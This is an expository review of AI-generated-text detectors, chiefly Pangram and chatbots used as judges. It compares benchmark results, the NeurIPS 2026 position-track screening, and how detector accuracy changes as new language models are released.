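Pangram releases new versions of its detector often. It announced version 3.0 in December 2025 (Pangram, 2025), version 3.1 five weeks later (Emi, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 3.1*, 2026) and version 3.2 in February 2026 (Thai, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, 2026). The table lists Pangram's release dates alongside those of three language models. The dates for two of the models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

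| Date | Detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Pangram 3.0 | |
| January 16, 2026 | Pangram 3.1 | |
| February 27, 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | |
| March 5, 2026 | | GPT-5.4 |
| May 13, 2026 | Pangram 3.3 | |
| May 15, 2026 | Pangram 3.3.1 | |
| May 18, 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | |
| July 29, 2026 | Technical report on Pangram 4 | |
| August 2026 | | Muse-Glimmer |
| September 3, 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra |

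Even small updates can change a detector's verdict. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's own description of that version, lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 and fewer false flags on English by non-native writers. Two days after the release, the company changed how the program divides documents longer than 450 words. Three days after that, a bug fix altered up to 3% of predictions.

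An update can also make some errors more common or change the scoring, so each test result holds only for the version tested. When Pangram announced version 3.3, it noted slightly more false flags on human text that had been through Google Translate. It also rescaled the detector's score, so a customer who had chosen a threshold using version 3.2 would have had to choose it again.

### Near-perfect scores on everyday writing

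Jabarian and Imas published the largest early comparison of the three services in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, made up of 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, keeping its substance and structure without copying its wording.

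Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages, and few on short ones. Its lowest AUROC for any combination of model and genre was 0.9979, on restaurant reviews written by Gemini. GPTZero also did worst on those reviews, with an AUROC of 0.96. A free RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text had AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.78 and was mostly worse than chance on news and résumés.

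Some of these figures slightly overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. For one set of results, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave each detector the largest gap between its TPR and FPR on the same passages they were testing. An editor has to choose a threshold before seeing the manuscripts. But Pangram also did very well at thresholds fixed in advance, so the choice of threshold can't account for much of its success.

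When Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram stayed within the limit without missing many more machine texts. The version they tested predates Pangram 3.0. They did not expect their results to last, and proposed regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test in the summer of 2026 with newer generators and detectors. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from plain prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

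| Detector | Machine passages missed | Human passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 297 | 0 of 495 |
| GPTZero (model of May 11, 2026) | 2 of 297 | 0 of 495 |
| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | 1 of 297 | 19 of 495 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction, where it flagged about one in ten human passages. All three services missed noticeably more machine text when the models imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing.

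The samples show that Pangram rarely fails on text like this, but they are too small to measure its miss rate precisely. Even with no misses in 297 passages, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

### Gaps on scientific writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days after Pangram 3.2 came out. Ren and colleagues tested Pangram after the release, mainly on scientific abstracts, and found that it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as machine-written or machine-assisted. It was nearly perfect on older models. Version 3.3 fixed the problem in May, 69 days after GPT-5.4 came out. A journal that adopted Pangram in April because of its published record could have missed most of the GPT-5.4 text in its submissions.

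Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 in September 2026, when it was still the default version. They submitted 5,000 human abstracts and 400 abstracts rewritten by each of the 23 model versions in their study. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract, a false positive rate of 0.02%. It missed the fewest rewrites from GPT-5, 26 of 400 (6.5%), and the most from Muse-Glimmer, 319 of 400 (79.8%).

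The scoring was generous to Pangram. A rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, so "AI-assisted" counted as a success. Pangram also received the rewrites with their original curved quotation marks and dashes, a clue that Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors did not have.

The low miss rate for GPT-5 is striking because detectors trained only on OpenAI's earlier models had failed on it. But GPT-5 was nine months old when Pangram 3.3.2 came out, so the company had had ample time to train on its text. Muse-Glimmer appeared about three months after Pangram 3.3.2, which therefore cannot have been trained on it. Age doesn't explain the whole pattern, since a language model's release date did not reliably predict Pangram's miss rate.

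The miss rate for abstracts rewritten by a model also varied by subject. It was highest for health research, at 45.2%, followed by life science (33.4%), physical science (31.4%) and social science (26.5%).

### Proofs and formulas

The newest of these tests covers mathematical writing. For *SnapJudge*, published in October 2026, researchers took scientific papers written before ChatGPT, removed one proof or ordinary paragraph at a time, gave a language model the rest of the paper, and asked it to write the missing passage in the original style. They submitted the results to Pangram both as LaTeX, the typesetting code in which mathematicians write, and as plain text extracted from a PDF, a process that garbles many formulas.

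The table shows the share of passages each detector caught, averaged over GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the rows with a reset threshold, the researchers ignored Pangram's own labels and chose a cut-off on its score that would flag 0.1% of human passages. The last row shows the detectors they trained on this kind of text, at the same false positive rate.

| Detector | Prose, LaTeX | Proofs, LaTeX | Prose, PDF text | Proofs, PDF text |
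|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, own labels | 58.1% | 13.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Pangram 3.3.2, reset threshold | 74.2% | 36.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Pangram 4, own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| Pangram 4, reset threshold | 90.8% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Detectors trained by the researchers | 95.7% | 93.8% | 92.0% | 87.7% |

Pangram 4 was clearly better than its predecessor but still missed about two thirds of the proofs. The last row shows that a detector can learn to tell these models' proofs from human ones. Another of the researchers' detectors, which reads an image of the page with the formulas intact, caught 91.8% of the proofs.

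To test whether detectors recognise machine proofs only by their mistakes, the researchers separately had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each proof was correct. Their detectors caught correct machine proofs almost as often as faulty ones, and never flagged a human proof for being wrong. The detectors evidently rely on the model's writing style, including how it sets out formulas, since detection fell sharply when the researchers removed the mathematics.

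Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the mathematical passages from the newest models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, as AI or mixed. The researchers' own text detector caught only 27.4% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before they retrained it.

An earlier experiment in the same project had given no warning of so large a drop. The researchers had left one model at a time out of the training data and tested a smaller version of their image detector on it. The detector caught 81.2% of the absent model's proofs, compared with 88.0% when it had trained on that model. But the absent model always had contemporaries in the training data, and detectors transfer best between models of the same period. Leaving out a model is a common way to estimate how a detector will cope with new releases, and it can give far too hopeful an answer. (The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-6 test used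 a different detector and a stricter threshold.)

### Why the results differ

Pangram appears in this evidence as both nearly perfect and unreliable. The table puts the tests of its verdicts in approximate date order.

| Test | Machine text | Pangram version | Machine texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Counterparts to news, reviews, novels and other everyday texts | Before 3.0 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
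| Ren and colleagues | Scientific writing by GPT-5.4 | Before the May 2026 update | 66% | Not comparable |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science from plain prompts | 3.3.2 | 0 of 297 | 0 of 495 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten scientific abstracts | 3.3.2 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the generator | 1 of 5,000 |
| *SnapJudge* | Missing passages in mathematical papers, as PDF text | 4 | 31% of prose, 68% of proofs | 1 of 3,000 |

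False positive rates are low in all of these tests, and the results conflict only on how much machine text the detectors miss. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when machine text should have been almost absent, and the detector flagged two.

The kind of text explains a good part of the difference between the tests' results. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4.1, which two of the tests used. The version of Pangram that Jabarian and Imas tested had an AUROC of at least 0.9998 on GPT-4.1's text in all six everyday genres. Pangram 4, a later and better detector, caught 87% of GPT-4.1's scientific prose in PDF form but only 28% of its proofs. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old by then, so the failure on proofs can't be due to a new generator. Language also matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports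 that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of machine text in languages other than English.

Rewriting seems to help text evade detection mainly when the text is scientific. Jabarian and Imas also had models reproduce the substance of human passages, and Pangram caught nearly all of the output. Epoch AI's plain prompts included scientific topics, and Pangram caught all 99 of those passages. The high miss rates come from tests in which a model had to restate a scientist's content in a scientist's style. That task leaves the model fewer choices in which its usual patterns can appear. However, the tests used different generators, so a direct comparison would need the same model to write scientific text both from a plain prompt and by rewriting a human passage.

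Many of Pangram's misses on mathematics occurred because its threshold was too high for this kind of text, although its scores separated most machine proofs from human ones. By its own labels, Pangram 4 flagged one of the 3,000 human passages in *SnapJudge*. Resetting the threshold to allow three false positives raised its detection of proofs from 36.3% to 87.5% on LaTeX and from 32.4% to 65.6% on PDF text. The exact gain is uncertain because the new threshold depends on the three highest-scoring human passages and could easily shift with another sample.

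Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors ran at a false positive rate of 1%, about fifty times Pangram's rate on their abstracts, so part of the gap between those detectors and Pangram must come from the threshold. Pangram would presumably have caught more of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites with a looser threshold, although Nakajima and Mizuno's pooled detector also missed a third of them at 1%.

The remaining cause is the time between a model's release and the detector's next update. In the clearest case, Pangram's fix came ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Pangram 4 came out five weeks before GPT-6 Astra, but it also caught only about a third of older models' proofs, so its poor result on GPT-6's mathematics is not entirely due to being out of date.

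### The maker's figures

Pangram's own results are better than most outside results. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one error in about 24,000 human texts, and a false negative rate (the share of machine texts missed) of 0.34%.

They also give an AUROC of 0.9916, which is too low to describe the same scores on the same texts as the other two figures. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts at an FPR of 0.0041% must catch at least that share at every higher FPR, so its AUROC must be at least about 0.9965. The reported AUROC may come from a harder collection of texts.

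Outside tests broadly support the claim about false positives. Two flags in 20,100 web pages is a rate of 0.01%, which could easily occur by chance if the true rate were 0.0041%. A precise check would be expensive. At a rate of 0.0041%, 100,000 human texts would yield only about four false flags. The Decoder gives Pangram 4's price as five cents per 100 words, so scoring 100,000 abstracts of 200 words would cost $10,000. Cost also limited the outside tests, and *SnapJudge* ran Pangram on only 3,000 of its pairs for that reason.

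The claimed miss rate does not carry over to mathematical or scientific text. This doesn't make the claim false, because the technical report excludes mathematical prompts. The gap is harder to excuse for version 3.3. Masrour and colleagues report that it missed 0.00% of 48,443 machine-written academic texts, but version 3.3.2 missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewritten abstracts, depending on the model that rewrote them. The company tests partly on unused examples from the same datasets it trains on, which are easier to detect than new text from a new generator. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents from newer models, with no false positives.

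### The NeurIPS rejections

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, which accepts papers that argue for a view, used Pangram 3.3.2 to enforce the track's rules on AI use. The rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes to the final text. The chairs explain how they used the detector in a blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*.

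Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it gives a probability above 0.75 that the window contains machine text. The paper's score is the share of its windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if its authors wrote many of the sentences. In the chairs' first run, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%.

The chairs worried that a little machine text could cause a long window to be classified as machine-written, so they repeated the analysis on the same papers with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. With the shorter windows, the detector also missed more machine text, and three of ten papers that the chairs had generated with ChatGPT now scored below 90%.

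Of the 178 papers rejected without review, 77 were rejected on the basis of a score of at least 90% alone. Another 79 scored at least 80% and raised other suspicions, such as an author with several solo submissions or another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or made no declaration. A further 123 papers with scores between 80% and 90% faced rejection unless their authors could show, with dated drafts, that they had developed the content themselves.

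As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, held before ChatGPT's release. None scored as high as 50%, but this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%, and people may write somewhat differently in 2026. The chairs also tried twelve ways of using a model on ten passages from those papers. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, but ten passages are a very small sample for a decision that affected 301 submissions.

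Pangram released version 3.3.2 on May 18, and the chairs set June 15 as the deadline for authors' evidence. If they had run the same screen in April, Pangram would not yet have had its update for GPT-5.4. Authors who used that model might then have passed while those who used an older one failed.

Pangram's errors also make a flag stronger evidence about a single paper than a human-written label. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, discusses what a detector's general accuracy implies about one text, after a dispute over a prize-winning short story. Suppose an editor thinks an abstract is equally likely to be human-written or a Muse-Glimmer rewrite. Nakajima and Mizuno's figures imply that if Pangram 3.3.2 labels it fully human-written, the probability that it is a rewrite falls only from 50% to 44%. If the suspected model is GPT-5, the same label lowers the probability to 6%. A flag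 is strong evidence in both cases because Pangram almost never flagged a human-written abstract.

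## Language models and people as detectors

In May 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for trusting a chatbot. *Frontier models need only one text* recounts the episode and argues that asking a chatbot would have been reasonable just a few months later, because the best ones now recognise machine text about as well as Pangram does.

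A chatbot can also be used as a detector. The user pastes in a text, asks who wrote it and gets a written answer. Unlike the detectors discussed so far, this method involves no training on labelled examples and no calculation from token probabilities. It used to work badly. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 missed most machine-written articles, while GPT-4 labelled almost everything as machine-written.

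### Fifteen models judging one another

Yuan and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and detectors. Two date from 2023 and early 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Mixtral 8x22B), five from 2024–25 (including GPT-4o), and eight from 2026 (including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The researchers took 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark, M4GT-Bench, with a matching prompt for each, such as a request for an account of the ideal gas law in 150 to 300 words. Every model answered every prompt in plain continuous prose, which produced 15,000 machine texts. Each model then labelled all 16,000 texts "human" or "machine" and explained its choice. The researchers discarded the 2.7% of answers that were empty or unreadable.

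Their main measure is the F1 score, calculated for each detector on one generator's 1,000 texts and the same 1,000 human texts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is calculated from the number of machine texts caught (TP), human texts wrongly flagged (FP) and machine texts missed (FN). The mean F1 was 22.8% for the oldest detectors, 52.5% for the middle group and 93.1% for the 2026 models.

The error rates are more informative than F1, which exaggerates part of this rise because it favors detectors that readily label texts "machine". A program that labels every text "machine" scores 2,000 / 3,000, or 67%, which is higher than the middle group's score, while one that labels every text "human" scores 0.

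| Detectors | Missed: text by 2023–24 models | Missed: text by 2024–25 models | Missed: text by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 models | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 models | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 models | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest detectors flagged 16–18% of machine texts and 13% of human ones, so they were barely better than guessing. The middle group caught far more machine text, but largely because it flagged more texts of both kinds. Only the 2026 models rarely missed machine texts and rarely flagged human ones.

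The averages for the older groups come from only a few models, which performed very differently. Providers had withdrawn many early models, which left only two in the oldest group. In the middle group, F1 ranged from 2.5% for Qwen2.5 to 75.5% for GPT-4o. The answer format may also have lowered the older models' scores, because it put the verdict before the explanation. Models that reason internally can still analyze the text before giving a verdict, but older models have to give the verdict immediately.

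The models' explanations suggest another reason for the improvement. GPT-3.5 labelled all 120 machine texts in a sample as human. Its explanation for one was that a language model could not write such a detailed literary analysis. DeepSeek-V3 treated the coherence and specific examples in a text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cited the same text's predictable transitions and uniform tone as signs of a machine. The older models apparently had outdated information about what machines can write. However, such explanations may be rationalisations and do not reliably show how a model reached its verdict.

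### Which detectors struggle with the newest text

The 2026 models missed 13.4% of text by 2026 generators, about twice the rate for older generators. This figure is an average over eight detectors of very uneven quality, so the increase may not mean that machine writing is becoming harder to detect. The next table shows each detector's average accuracy for each group of generators. Humans wrote half the texts in each test.

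| Detector | Accuracy on 2024–25 generators | Accuracy on 2026 generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.4% | 83.2% |

The three weakest detectors account for more than four fifths of the average fall. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on the newest generators as on the older ones. The newer text had therefore lost some features that the weaker detectors relied on, but the strongest detectors still recognised it easily.

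Models had no consistent advantage in detecting their own text. Four of the 15 detected their own text significantly better than text by other models of the same period, and three did significantly worse. Gemini's accuracy was 94.2% on its own text and about 99% on text by the other 2026 models.

### Detection skill and general capability

*Frontier models need only one text* covers more models and more kinds of writing. Its corpus has 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. The researchers asked each model who wrote each document's prose and who came up with its ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation. The answers can differ, as when a person has a chatbot write up their argument, or writes a story in their own words from a chatbot's plot.

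To track progress over time, 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 were tested on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from August 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time and about the ideas 54% of the time. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75% and 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94% and 97%.

Each percentage is an average that gives equal weight to the four combinations of human or machine prose and ideas. Only 50 documents, all short stories, combine a machine's ideas with a person's prose, but they count for a quarter of the average. Changing the verdict on one of them moves the average by half a percentage point.

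Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, also tended to be better detectors. Across the 61 models with an index score, the correlation between that score and the share of documents a model got right on both questions was 0.94.

General ability and detection accuracy both rise over time, so they would be correlated even if ability had no effect on detection. Models released close together give a better comparison. GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna both came out in September 2026. Astra identified the writer correctly in 92.6% of the sample documents, and Luna in 79.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released two weeks apart, scored 90.9% and 76.9%. A recent release date is evidently not enough for the higher scores. But the larger models may also have been trained on more machine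 text, so we can't tell from these pairs how much of the gap comes from reasoning ability and how much from exposure to that text.

The best chatbots matched Pangram at detecting text that a machine had both conceived and written. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of such documents in the full corpus, and Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7%. The chatbots are also cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, while Pangram costs $376. One of the study's authors works at Pangram.

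Chatbots did less well on human text that a model had rewritten or polished. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon each missed 17% to 19% of it. Some of these misses are debatable, because the corpus counts any text that has passed through a model as machine prose. In the lightest edits from one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after heavier editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents.

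### Whether the models had seen the texts before

The training data of new models may include the public human texts. A model could then label a passage from an old benchmark "human" because the passage was in its training data, and label unfamiliar passages "machine", without assessing the writing. Its accuracy would rise with the size and recency of its training data even if it had not become better at distinguishing human from machine style.

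Yuan and colleagues can't rule this out, because all their human texts come from a benchmark that has been public since 2024. Traces of how the benchmark was made may also help detection. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled one human text after attributing its omissions to extraction or formatting. The generators had instructions to write clean prose, so their texts would rarely contain such flaws.

*Frontier models need only one text* checked for memorisation by testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. Opus correctly identified who wrote the prose 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for fiction in the main corpus, and Sol did so 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.1%. This is good evidence that memorised texts don't explain the results for fiction. However, the test included only 50 stories that people had both conceived and written,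 and the two models being tested had written all the machine prose.

A second check used 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026. Nobody knew for certain who had written these, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts as the answers: 188 machine-written and 812 human. Four leading chatbots agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of the articles, but a program that labelled every article human would have agreed on 81%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon each labelled as human more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram had flagged as machine-written. Pangram rarely flags human text, so many of these were probably real misses, which would be a much higher miss rate than on the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled only about 5% of the flagged articles as human.

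The researchers also checked whether the models were relying only on old dates. They changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and ran the detectors again. For each of the three leading models they tested, at most four verdicts on either question changed, about as many as when they reran the unchanged text. The change had a larger effect on the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to machine.

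Using new texts doesn't remove every effect of training, because a model may still recognise the author. In another experiment in the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of more than 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Recognising a well-known novelist's style can help a model label a new story "human", but it won't help with a student's essay. In September 2026, the company Vals AI ran a test on private writing samples, which models are unlikely to have seen. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors on these samples too.

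### People who often use chatbots

Exposure to machine text seems to help human readers as well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often write with language models each read 300 articles and explained their verdicts. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

In their 1,500 explanations, the readers often mentioned vocabulary, sentence structure, grammar and originality, according to the summary by Yuan and colleagues. These clues could mislead them, as words such as "delve" and "crucial" contributed to false accusations, while contractions and colloquial language let machine text pass as human.

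A reader's knowledge can therefore go out of date, just as a classifier can. Someone who learned in 2024 to distrust "delve" would find that habit of little use by 2026. People who keep using new models may update their habits without noticing, but the 2025 experiment predates GPT-5 and can't show whether they do. Neither of the 2026 studies asked people to judge the texts, so they don't show how readers would compare with the latest chatbots.

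### Which side improves faster

In Yuan and colleagues' grid of detectors and generators, the oldest models averaged 51.5% accuracy on text from their own period, the middle group 61.9% and the 2026 models 91.5%. In this experiment, detectors improved faster than generators became harder to detect.

A chatbot used as a detector can become less accurate on newer text if it isn't updated. The 2024–25 models were right 61.9% of the time on text from their own period and 57.7% of the time on text by 2026 models. Replacing them with 2026 models raised accuracy on the newer text to 91.5%. Users can get this improvement by switching to a new release, without collecting examples or training anything.

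It is less clear how long a strong chatbot stays useful as a detector after its release. *Frontier models need only one text* offers some indirect evidence from a task in which models had to name the source of a machine text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by three models from before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026, so its knowledge of particular versions was clearly out of date. It still named the right company for 94.7% of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 98.7% of texts by Gemini 4 Argon. Both models came out within three weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, so these results test its durability over only a very short period.

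Detectors can't keep improving at their recent pace, because the best are already close to 100% on ordinary machine text. Generators have more room to change, and the total variation distance between human and machine writing limits how well any detector can perform. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) calls it unlikely that any human editor or technology can keep telling the two apart. Results since then are evidence against this for text written from plain prompts, but they provide little evidence about text from a determined writer with a better model.

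More capable models are also better at imitation. In Epoch AI's test, commercial detectors missed 10–18% of machine passages written in the style of real authors. *Frontier models need only one text* gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of Reddit users and their forums and asked it for two comments in each user's style. Opus had rated 166 of the users as familiar and had also recognised them from real comments. For 74 of these, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person. Such text could fool a detector that relies on recognising authors.

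### Low false positive rates

Neither study can establish how often chatbots would mistake human writing for machine text in practice. The 2026 models that Yuan and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 3.6% of human texts on average, well above the 1% that many testers allow.

The rate at which human texts were wrongly flagged also varied greatly between models with similar accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right about 98.9% of the time on almost every generator, which suggests that most of its errors came from the human texts common to all the tests. If so, it flagged about 20 of the 1,000 human texts. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only two or three. The researchers asked the models for a verdict without a score, so an editor could not raise a threshold to reduce these errors.

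*Frontier models need only one text* prompts language models to score a document by estimating the share of its prose that AI produced. With the cut-off at one half, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human documents and Pangram flagged none. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten. The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. When the researchers asked Sol only who had the ideas, it wrongly attributed 22.9% of human ideas to AI, compared with 2.2% with the full prompt.

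Even 9,687 documents are too few to rank the best detectors. A detector with one false positive could have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.05%, and a detector with none could have a rate of up to about 0.03%. The researchers had also removed all non-English documents and others whose human authorship they doubted, such as machine-translated web spam. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means the detectors were tested on cleaner documents than most editors or teachers receive.

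Detectors are even harder to test on current human writing. The leading chatbots flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of the November 2026 news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written ones that Pangram had missed. A university that checks 100,000 student essays a year would wrongly accuse ten students at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and 500 at a rate of 0.5%.

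## Estimating a rate of decay

The published tests found that detectors performed much worse on some new model versions and no worse on others, but none of the tests gives a rate of decay. Their figures allow rough estimates in three forms: the points of AUROC a detector loses per year, the slope of a regression on release dates, and the chance that a given release will defeat the detector.

### Points lost per year

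EvoBench gives a date for almost every GPT and Claude version it covers. Dividing the change in a detector's average AUROC between a family's first and last dated versions by the time between them gives a yearly slope. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell by 6.54 points (0.0654) between the GPT-4o versions of May 13 and November 20, 2024, which are 191 days apart:

−6.54 × 365 / 191 ≈ −12.5 points a year

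Yu and colleagues published the AUROCs but no yearly figures, so the slopes in the table are not theirs. The Llama dates come from Nakajima and Mizuno, who tested the same two models.

| Family | First and last dated version | Days between | Fast-DetectGPT, points a year | RADAR, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023, April 2024 | 301 | −1.9 | −8.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, November 2024 | 191 | −12.5 | −5.9 |
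| Claude Sonnet | February 2024, October 2024 | 236 | −14.5 | −11.7 |
| Claude Haiku | March 2024, October 2024 | 229 | −40.8 | −3.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | July 2024, November 2024 | 133 | −2.9 | +3.3 |

EvoBench lists no dates for the Qwen models, but both detectors did better on Qwen2.5 than on Qwen1.5, by 3.2 and 2.2 points.

The two detectors decayed fastest on different model families. Claude Haiku has by far the steepest slope for Fast-DetectGPT but one of the gentlest for RADAR. An average over the table would therefore depend mostly on which detectors and families Yu and colleagues included. Binoculars also decayed unevenly across families. Liu and colleagues report that its AUROC moved by at most 0.009 across GPT-4 versions and by 0.064 across Claude Sonnet versions.

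All these slopes cover less than a year, so converting them to yearly rates magnifies any error. Yu and colleagues measured part of the noise by generating new texts from three unchanged models. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC changed by 1.2 points on one of them and 0.2 on the other two. Over GPT-4o's 191 days, a random change of 1.2 points would look like a slope of 2.3 points a year. The choice of human texts adds more noise, so the GPT-4 and Llama slopes for Fast-DetectGPT could easily be zero.

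A slope calculated from two points also can't show whether the rate changed between them. For Claude Sonnet, which has an intermediate version from June 2024, Fast-DetectGPT's slope was about +2 points a year before that version and −30 after it, so the −14.5 in the table doesn't describe either period.

The estimated rate depends just as much on which models count as one family. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o count as one series, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falls by about 4.5 points in 17 months, or 3 points a year. This decline is slower than for GPT-4o alone because the AUROC rose by about 3.5 points between the last GPT-4 version and the first GPT-4o, which came out 34 days later. AUROC can also differ between models released at the same time. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.83 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.78 on GPT-4, in versions that both date from January 25, 2024.

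Extending the lines gives absurd results. On the Claude Haiku slope, Fast-DetectGPT would have reached chance by March 2025 and an AUROC of zero by the end of May 2026. At zero, it would rank every human text as more likely to be machine-written than any machine text, so reversing its ranking would separate the two perfectly.

Even in a longer series, the slope depends on the starting version. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Fast-DetectGPT on OpenAI models spanning three years. Its TPR on rewritten abstracts rose from 0.1% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to an average of 2.7% for the three GPT-5.6 versions of June 2026, or about 0.9 points a year. Measured from GPT-4o of November 2024, for which it was 8.5%, the TPR fell by 3.6 points a year. The detector was close to useless throughout, so neither slope is good evidence about decay.

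### Regressions on release date

A regression uses every version instead of only the first and last, so one odd result has less influence. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors to mark the machine-written passages in a collection of English and Russian texts, some of which mix human and machine writing. They calculated an F1 score over these passages for each generator, then fitted a straight line to the scores against release date.

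For the detector built on Mistral-7B, F1 rose by 0.109 a year across 29 generators, so newer models were easier to detect. Release date accounted for 40% of the variation between generators (R² = 0.40). For the other detector, built on the smaller mmBERT, F1 rose by 0.045 a year across 28 generators, with an R² of 0.05. Chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep about a quarter of the time.

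Tolstykh and colleagues advise against concluding, even from the stronger result, that detectors do better on some generators because they are newer. The oldest generators in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and the first 7-billion-parameter Llama from early 2023, are small open models that were rare in the detectors' training data, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were common. Release date is therefore partly a proxy for how much of a generator's text was in the training data.

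The test set has the same imbalance. Of its 4,716 mixed texts, 4,539 came from leading proprietary models and only 32 from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The Mistral-based detector had an F1 of 0.83 on the proprietary models and 0.48 on the small ones. The regression still counts each generator as one point, so a generator with a handful of texts can affect the fitted line as much as one with hundreds.

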